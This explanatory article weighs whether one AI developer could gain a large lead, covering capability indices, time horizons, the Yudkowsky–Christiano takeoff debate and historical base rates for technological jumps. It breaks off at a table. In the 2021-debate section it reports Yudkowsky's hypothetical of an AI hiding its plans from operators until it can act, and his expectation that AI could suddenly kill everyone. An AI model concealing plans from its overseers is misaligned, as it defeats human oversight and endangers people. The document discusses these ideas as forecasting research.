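# Could one AI developer leap ahead of its rivals, and how would governments respond?

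## What counts as a breakthrough and how a lead is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest of its time, and only a few companies can build one. As of December 2026, three American developers lead: OpenAI, whose newest model is GPT-6.2 Astra; Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2; and Google, with Gemini 4 Neon. Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok) follow, as do the Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the models. Rankings of the top models differ. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work, while Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks it second on its own index.

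If an AI developer finished a model much stronger than its rivals' models and governments found out, officials would want to know how far ahead the developer was and how soon others would catch up. They would have time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty if the lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Researchers have disagreed for about two decades over whether such a large lead is likely, partly because people use "breakthrough" to mean several different things and measure leads on scales with no fixed unit.

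### A jump, a faster trend and a smooth acceleration

The usual technical term for a breakthrough in this debate is a discontinuity. The standard definition comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a study of whether progress is likely to leap on the way to AI with human-level general ability. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. Discontinuities of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology.

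AI Impacts admits that the definition leaves room for judgement, because analysts must decide how to extend the past trend. If a quantity doubles every year, an analyst who extends it as a straight line will see a jump every year, while one who expects doubling will see none. AI Impacts also excludes the moment when a measure first rises from zero. When a new brand of scooter goes into production, the number in existence rises from zero to one, which the definition would count as infinitely many years of progress even though the change is uninformative.

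A jump in capability is different from a lasting change in the rate of progress, though people often confuse the two. A jump raises the level once, and progress then continues at its old pace. A faster rate may come without a dramatic release, but the distance from the old trend grows every month. AI had both in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, and the second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth, which comes from a test called WeirdML that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single line did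 best. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other skills may have gained less.

On Epoch AI's general capability index, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since. In mid-September 2024, the gap between the two trend lines was a little under 5 points. This jump equaled roughly nine months of progress at the older pace, which is small by AI Impacts' standard. Two years at the faster rate then added about 16 points beyond what the older rate would have given, over three times as much as the jump itself.

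Progress can be both very fast and smooth. Suppose a measure gains one point in its first month, and each month's gain is 20% larger than the last. In the 24th month, it gains about 66 points. Someone who sees only the start and the end will suspect a sudden break, but the monthly gain grew at a constant rate, and a careful observer could have predicted the curve early on. AI Impacts describes a similar pattern in the feedback loop where AI improves AI. Each step would be only slightly faster than the last, so there would strictly be no discontinuity, though it might feel like one from outside.

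These possibilities are hard to tell apart in the first weeks after a surprising model appears, because observers have just one new point above the trend line. Only the next few models will show whether progress has returned to its old slope.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers make these models out of computing power, data, algorithms and the work of research staff. AI Impacts divides the use of computing power into searching for a good design, training a particular system, and running that system afterwards. The data include text, code, images, and problems with checkable answers, which developers can use to train a model by rewarding success (reinforcement learning). Algorithms are the methods for turning the other inputs into a working model. The inputs partly substitute for one another. For example, a method that gets the same result from half the computation helps as much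 as doubling the number of chips.

Computing power mostly grows slowly, because chips, buildings and grid connections take months or years to put in place. However, a company can quite quickly move much of the computing power it already owns onto one training run. AI Impacts doubts that this would cause a jump, because developers would already be using more hardware if it brought outsized gains for little money. A jump would therefore require some reason why the opportunity opened only now. The stock of human writing also grows slowly, although a developer may buy or generate a new kind of data. Research staff take time to hire and train, but that limit would weaken if AI systems did the research, because a company can run as many copies of a system as it has chips for.

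Algorithms are the most likely source of a sudden change, because a new idea can appear suddenly and run on existing hardware. But it is seldom clear afterwards that a single idea caused the change. Around the 2024 speed-up, developers began to spend more computation on answering each question, used more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months. Epoch AI groups these changes together and does not say how much each contributed.

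### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Detecting a jump or a lead requires a scale that lasts. Epoch AI estimates that a single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems with a score, is useful for one to three years before the best models come close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, one of the developers that the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method.

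The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify,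 because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of its capability.

A single number for "capability" makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This tendency is fairly strong. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement), and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different subjects. Different companies can still lead in different subjects. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

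The time horizon is a more concrete measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the success rate on that curve falls to 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The horizon for 80% success is shorter.

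Neither instrument has natural units of capability. This is obvious for the ECI, because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless and asks readers to look at differences, treating a gain of 10 points as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That equality depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. The curve is a standard choice, but another might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Scores also change when new results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166 on 23 October, a gap of 3 points, while Lee had a gap of 2 between the same models.

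Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, which are not units of ability. If a model's horizon goes from five hours to ten, the gain in hours equals all the progress AI had made up to the five-hour model, but it is still only one doubling, the same as going from one minute to two. Researchers usually count doublings. When the ECI launched, one doubling of METR's horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 ECI points, though that ratio may not hold.

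These scores are also imperfect measures of how well a model does useful work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

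Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, here called the AECI. A reference note titled *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Its data overlaps little with public data, so scores on Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scales cannot be compared directly.

### Ahead of trend and ahead of rivals

Capability has no natural unit, so the practical way to measure a lead is to convert points into months of past progress, as the definition of a discontinuity already does. Anyone doing this has to specify which period they are using, because six ECI points were a year's progress before reasoning models and are about five months' progress now.

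Take an invented index on which a developer's best model normally rises 12 points a year, or one point a month. In two months it rises from 100 to 106. That is six months of progress in two, so the developer is four months ahead of its trend. How far ahead of a rival it is depends on facts about the rival that the calculation never used:

| The rival's situation | Rival two months ago | Rival now | Developer's position |
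|---|---|---|---|
| Started level, normal progress | 100 | 102 | 4 points ahead (four months) |
| Started 5 points ahead, normal progress | 105 | 107 | 1 point behind |
| Started 6 points behind, normal progress | 94 | 96 | 10 points ahead (ten months) |
| Started level, found the same method | 100 | 106 | Level |

The last column shows how many months the rival needs, at its normal pace, to reach the developer's current level. It is calculated by dividing the gap by that pace. By then the developer will have improved further. If both keep gaining a point a month, a rival four months behind stays four months behind, and it can catch up only by improving faster than the developer.

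These measures also give different results for real models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and it scored 161.7 points in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. That was 1.6 points above the trend line, or about six weeks of progress. The best model any other company had released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9, so OpenAI led by almost six points, or about five months of progress at the same rate. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. It is unclear whether Fable 5 is really ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, because their 90% intervals each span about six points and overlap almost entirely.

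Those figures also leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in April but did not make generally available. Mantell and Stewart place it above GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so anyone comparing only released models would have picked the wrong company as the leader, at least in that field.

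## The case that AI progress comes in jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. He debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and set out his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He thinks that improving a mind's design brings much larger gains than adding more minds or making them faster, and that a few insights into design may account for most of the difference. Whoever finds such an insight first could turn a mediocre system into a very capable one without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky also expects AI systems to improve themselves, though a jump does not depend on that.

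A jump could come from a large improvement, or from a small one that carries a system over a threshold beyond which many abilities arrive together. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the second case to a nuclear reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, but grows exponentially if each releases slightly more than one, even though the physics has hardly changed.

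Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected the arguments for a jump and replied to them because the debate had changed few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), she wrote that she did not yet find any of them very compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The most obvious difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. They grew in small steps over a few million years, a short time in evolution, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that AI could probably cross one too.

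Yudkowsky has explained the gap in different ways. The 2025 supplement describes the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. In 2013 he thought that most of the difference was almost certainly in the brain's algorithms, since evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. The explanation matters for AI because other rich developers will soon follow one that crosses a threshold just by adding computing power, but a developer that needs an insight to cross it may be able to keep the insight secret.

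AI Impacts has two objections. The first is that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not science or spaceflight, and early humans may not have been so far ahead by that measure. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they will probably build systems somewhat worse than humans before they build better ones.

The other objection is that humans may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language, which lets a whole population accumulate knowledge. If pooling knowledge was a one-time gain, it cannot be repeated. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just over that threshold, since they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another as AI systems might. But he accepts that the first 1% of pooling could be worth more than the other 99%. The supplement also concedes that AI has had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so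 acquiring them may not act as a threshold for it. The comparison shows that gradual changes in brains can have very uneven results, but it is weak evidence that AI still has a similar threshold to cross.

### The missing component

A machine that lacks one vital part may do almost nothing, however good the other parts are. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares a jump in AI progress to a machine becoming far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the missing part in AI could be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

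Improving one part of a system could produce a jump if the system needs every part to work. Suppose a project needs ten parts, each of which works or fails independently. If nine parts each work 90% of the time and the tenth works 10% of the time, the project succeeds about 4% of the time. Bringing the tenth part up to 90% raises that to about 35%. A reader commenting on Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) gave the atomic bomb as an example, in which many separate improvements each left the explosive yield at zero but together produced 22 kilotons.

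AI Impacts replies that people spend more on a goal when they expect a larger payoff. If guns that fired at just over 500 metres per second were a hundred times as useful as slower ones, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make them. The speed of guns would then jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, because they leapt in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

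This reply is convincing when everyone can see what AI systems lack. If the problem is poor memory, many companies will work on memory, and partial fixes will probably appear before a complete one. The reply is less convincing when nobody knows what is missing, because companies then can't match their spending to the payoff. Cost-effectiveness is also the wrong way to measure a lead, since the first country with an atomic bomb was far ahead militarily regardless of what the bomb had cost.

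### A single general algorithm

If the method behind general intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in one or two steps, each bringing a huge gain. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* lists some of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting powerful undiscovered insights. Two are that human mental abilities have a common factor, as one would expect if they shared a mechanism, and that human reasoning has many specific failings that a better design might avoid.

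Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go without human games or other human knowledge of how to play, and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one large gain, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of the usual size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations, which have a remarkably similar distribution in most research fields once divided by the field's average. If AI advanced in unusually large steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they were not. Hanson later noted that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case they would look the same however large the top advances were.

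AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are still rare. So anyone who expects a single algorithm to cause a jump needs a reason to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions, or that simple inventions usually cause jumps.

Language models have made this argument harder to defend, at least for current methods. In a late 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for the gradual view, which Paul Christiano was then defending against him. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the decisive algorithm to come later, in a qualitatively different kind of AI that works more like a brain (*Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*). This is possible, but the record of language models can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

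### Computing power already built

Researchers call existing computing power an overhang if a new method could use it at once. For instance, if a company runs 100,000 copies of a model and finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation, it can run a million copies on the same chips. AI Impacts explains that the overhang might be large because searching for a good design probably takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. So by the time the search succeeds, developers will have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies.

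AI Impacts replies that nearly all software can be copied to many machines. A new audio player can spread to millions of them, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. AI Impacts did allow that human-level software would have been a huge improvement on whatever computers were running around 2018. That exception is smaller today because large data centres already run capable AI models, and a new model mostly runs on chips that its predecessor used. A hardware overhang could still make a secret insight much more valuable to a company that owns a lot of chips.

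### Many small advances or a few large ones

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large packages instead of many small ones. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a team that finds a big lump might jump far ahead of the others. But he doubts that AI is unusually lumpy, because research on innovation shows that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements.

A simple model shows why the size of each advance matters. In it, two developers start level and each gains an average of 12 points a year on some index. They make advances at random times, independently of each other, and keep them secret. The table shows how far apart they are likely to be after a year.

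| Average number of advances per developer | Size of each advance | Typical gap | Chance that one developer leads by 6 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 12 | 1 point | 4.9 points | 26% |
| 1 | 12 points | 17 points | 69% |

Luck mostly averages out when there are many small advances. A developer that has a good year might make 131 of them instead of 120, which puts it about one point above average. When a developer makes only one large advance a year on average, it has a 37% chance of making none and a 26% chance of making two or more. The typical gap in the table is the standard deviation of the difference between the developers. If each makes n advances of size s on average, this is

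typical gap = s × √(2n) = √(24s), because n × s = 12

Advances that are a hundred times as large therefore make the typical gap ten times as wide.

The result also depends on the secrecy assumption. If each developer could copy the other's advances after three months, only the last three months of discoveries would separate them. In the bottom row, the chance of a lead of 6 points or more at any given moment would then be about 35%. Yudkowsky recognised this in 2013, pointing out that early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not acquire human genes, whereas a poorer country can import a richer one's knowledge and grow faster. His conditions for one AI project to pull away include a small number of leading projects that publish little, and a basic improvement in algorithms that no rival shares. He also thought that AI designs might differ so much that projects could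 not easily use each other's improvements.

### Where past gains came from

Training records offer some evidence of how far AI progress has come in jumps. Researchers measure an improved method by how much computation it saves. A method that needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same performance is a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. That gain could have come from many small improvements or a few big ones.

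In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its newer components for older ones to see how much more computation it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the Transformer itself, predicted a combined reduction by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was only 7.9.

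Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the curves gave an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets and, for an early form of the Transformer, 352 times at 2023 budgets. A second change, Chinchilla scaling, corrected how developers divided computation between making a model larger and giving it more data, which increased efficiency by another factor of 3.7 by 2023. Together the two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360 times that they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

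These numbers involve a lot of extrapolation, since all the test models had fewer than 30 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The two changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the estimated difference between the curves by 25% either way, but the exact multiples are much less certain. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total, and better data or many small improvements could account for the difference. The analysis stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models.

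This finding gives considerable support to people who expect jumps. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as more "punctuated" than the smooth trends suggest, with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement. Yudkowsky and Soares conceded too much when they wrote that the Transformer "wasn't that big of a boost" over competing designs. The finding also weakens arguments from smooth curves, because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In one projection, the same series of models gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Because architectural changes like the Transformer look modest in small tests, a developer with more computing power than its rivals might be the first to notice one.

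People who expect gradual progress can reply that the benefits of the Transformer arrived over years, as computing budgets grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more computing power makes such ideas easier to find. Even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. If several companies reach the same scale at about the same time, they may well find the same ideas. Rivals did not need to rediscover the Transformer, because Google researchers published it in 2017, so the largest algorithmic advance in the study gave its inventors no lasting monopoly.

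The count also depends on what one calls an algorithm. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain comes from better training data, though he relies on experience and gives no detailed evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes tries to explain why matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, now costs about $73 instead of $43,000. He roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this 600-fold fall, learning algorithms 5, fitting the software to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. Companies can improve data piece by piece, which favours the view that progress is gradual.

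Byrnes nevertheless sees support for a sudden change. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, core learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. If researchers usually get close to the limit of a new approach soon after finding it, a successor to language models could go from unimpressive to extremely capable with little work in between. He does not think the history of language models is strong evidence for this, and he says he has no experience training them.

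### What this view predicts

If the strong version of this view is right, a new model should appear that is years ahead of the trend, with little sign of it in earlier models. It should improve at many unrelated tasks at once, because they all depend on the same insight or threshold. Rivals with similar staff and hardware should stay well behind until they learn the idea, and then catch up suddenly. The developer that makes the jump might not have been in the lead before. If progress were continuous, slightly weaker versions would come first. If AI research by AI were the main cause, an existing leader would pull away step by step.

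The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 only partly fits the idea that AI progress comes in jumps. They sped up progress on three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, but a faster trend is not the same as a single model years ahead of the old trend.

Smooth progress is only weak evidence against a threshold, because Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how far away the thresholds are, and they give no date or capability level by which a jump should have happened. A single model far above the trend would not settle the matter for Hanson either, though he has said a second one straight after it would count for more.

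## The case that AI progress is continuous, even when it is fast

Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that AI will improve without large jumps. He once led alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) at OpenAI and later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano inherited the position from Hanson. Christiano made his main argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He claims that slightly weaker AI will come shortly before powerful AI and will already have transformed the world, so whoever builds the more powerful system will be only a little ahead. He does not claim that powerful AI is far away or that it will change the world slowly.

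### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

Christiano argues that for most goals, it is easier to find a slightly worse method than a good one. If many people are pursuing the goal, and the slightly worse method is almost as useful, someone will develop it first. So before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably have one that is a little less intelligent. Christiano then argues that this lesser AI would raise economic growth and military strength by nearly as much. When the better system arrives, its owner will face rivals who already have something almost as good.

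Competition stops any company from getting a large jump cheaply. Suppose a company could double the value of its models with a change in training that costs $10 million to find. If a dozen companies are spending billions on research and can all see the opportunity, one of them will take it early, while the models are still weak, and the rest will soon follow. Alexander compares a jump to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would leap from almost nothing to millions on the day it opened one, but a company interested in profit would have done so much earlier. Christiano gives a similar explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which is that evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness.

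AI Impacts uses similar reasoning against another argument for jumps, which is that a machine needs some minimum of every skill before it can replace a worker. By then it will be far better than the worker at some of them, so those skills might seem to arrive suddenly. But people can cover for the machine's weak skills, with some loss of efficiency, so a company can use the machine before it can replace the worker entirely, and its effects build up gradually.

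The argument depends on several groups trying to build the same thing and knowing roughly where to look. It also fails if a slightly worse version of it is nearly useless, as people who believe in thresholds expect.

### How often past technologies jumped

If Christiano is right about invention in general, large jumps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts (2015) began a survey to test this, and last updated it in 2021. The researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They checked 38 measures, including the size of warships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They recorded any advance equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and classed those equal to more than a century as large.

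They found 88 discontinuities, spread over 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of the 88 were large. Many of these depended on exactly how the researchers drew the earlier trend. When they kept only the large discontinuities that survived small changes in the trend line, 14 remained, in 12 trends. Ten events caused all 14, since one invention can break records on several measures. These are some of the large jumps in the survey:

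| Advance | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Argon flashes | Brightness of artificial light | About 1,000 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
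| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve trends out of 38 is a base rate of 32%. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a later debate, mentions that Nuño Sempere got 24% when he tried to choose technologies without that bias. It also reports that the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued for a still lower starting estimate for AI, perhaps 5%.

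The 32% figure is the share of trends that jumped at some point in the whole period studied, which was often centuries. For a trend that lasted 200 years, that is about a 0.2% chance per year. This annual rate shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because far more AI research happens in a year than shipbuilding research did in 1700. But a 32% base rate does not mean that a third of new AI models should be expected to leap ahead.

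Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as its size or speed, 11 had a large discontinuity, but none of the six that came closest to tracking overall performance did. Even nuclear weapons, which leapt in energy per weight, did not clearly leap in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, broke the altitude record but was not much of a military success. This pattern fits Christiano's argument, because people put most of their effort into what they value most and are less likely to leave easy gains there. It suggests that a broad measure of AI capability is less likely to jump than one particular skill. But a jump in one skill could still give a developer a dangerous lead if that skill had military uses, as energy per weight did.

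AI Impacts found little sign of jumps in AI itself. Between 1984 and 2018, it found no sudden gain in the ratings of chess programs equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found no such jump from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made neural networks popular, though it had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

An obvious objection to the survey is that the researchers used their judgement to choose which trends to study, which measure to use for each, and which curve to extend. The result can depend on the choice of curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one expects exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one expects the growth rate itself to keep rising (a hyperbolic curve). For Royal Navy warships, the same change of curve removes all 17 discontinuities.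 The choice of trends probably made jumps look too common, but picking a curve after seeing the data can make them look too rare.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the later debate, doubted that a base rate was useful at all. He argued that someone predicting the effect of the first atomic bomb should study the physics of bombs and ignore the history of steam engines and telescopes. Shah answered that nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump even before the first one was tested, and that he saw no comparable reason to expect one in AI.

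The survey also excluded jumps worth less than ten years of progress, although an AI developer two years ahead of its rivals would already be a serious problem for governments. The survey is decent evidence that a leap worth a century of progress is unlikely, but it helps much less in judging the chance of one worth 18 months.

### The 2021 debate and the Olympiad forecasts

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat and then debated it with Christiano, who wrote it. Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that some weaker forerunner nearly always exists, but denied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He pointed out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to known techniques and yet broke the trend in computer Go. He also asked which earlier company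 had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value.

The Amazon example is weak, because Amazon grew over many years in full view of its competitors. AlphaGo is a better example, but its developers put much more engineering into Go than any earlier team had. Christiano's argument applies to goals that many well-funded groups are already pursuing, which is true of advanced AI but was not true of computer Go. Yudkowsky replies that these groups may all be pursuing the wrong approaches. He thinks Christiano assumes that the path to advanced AI is widely known and obviously profitable, whereas Yudkowsky himself expects it to include secrets that one project could find first.

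Yudkowsky has a stronger argument about obstacles outside AI. Even if AI improves smoothly, he wrote, "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day will change little, because design is no longer the slow part of getting a vaccine to patients. Weak AI might therefore barely affect the economy until some system is capable enough to get round the obstacles. Deception is another of his examples. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them might act, so a small difference in ability could make an enormous difference to what happens.

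AI's capabilities could therefore rise smoothly on every test while its effects on the world arrive all at once. Christiano defined a slow takeoff by its economic effects. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Neither prediction could be checked in time to be useful, and the participants often misunderstood each other when they looked for predictions they could test sooner.

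Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear test, the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his probability of an AI winning gold as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page, quotes Christiano's final wording from February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 Olympiads could win gold at it, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. He had raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky spent less time on his, and spoke of an AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025.

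The difference in deadlines turned out not to matter. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level result within days. A comment on Redwood Research's blog quotes OpenAI as stressing that its system was a general language model, not a specialised mathematics program. Both men had thought a gold-medal result unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability.

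An AI winning gold is very weak evidence about who is right in general. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who began by trusting their ways of forecasting equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, which statisticians call one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, since he gave that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%. Someone who started out fairly confident in either view would need to see several results like this, all pointing the same way, before changing their mind.

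The forecasts also tested how fast AI would improve more than whether it would jump. A steady trend that was steeper than Christiano expected would have produced the same medal, and two companies reaching the same level in the same month looks more like a shared trend than a secret insight. People who expect gradual progress were also not the only ones whose forecasts were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics were among the furthest off, AI experts also underestimated progress, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies.

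### A faster trend shared by several developers

The trend did become steeper. Epoch AI examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the ECI scores of the 17 that had set a new record. The best fit put the change in slope at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, by about 40%.

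With only 17 points, the details are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the one for the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, so a curve that steepened gradually throughout might fit just as well. When Epoch AI tested more curves in its 2026 study, several accelerating ones did well on individual measures.

This result can't show that progress was continuous, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, which ruled out a jump. The 2026 study allowed for a jump and found one, along with a faster trend. That jump was far too small for AI Impacts to have recorded. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the older pace, which here would be more than 80 points, and the best score rose by only about 28 points in 2024 and 2025 combined.

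Which developers sped up matters more for whether one gains a lead. Suppose two developers are level and each gains 8.3 points a year. If only one speeds up to 15.5 points a year, it will be about 7 points ahead after a year, or about ten months of progress at the other's pace. The gap will keep growing for as long as their speeds differ. If the second developer adopts the same methods after six months, the gap stops growing at 3.6 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace. The lead from a faster method therefore depends on how long rivals take to adopt it, and no one gains a lead if all developers speed up equally at the same time.

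Epoch AI's data show that most of the leading developers shared this one. The table gives the best model from each company in the data at the end of 2024 and 2025.

| Developer | Best ECI score, end of 2024 | Best ECI score, end of 2025 | Gain |
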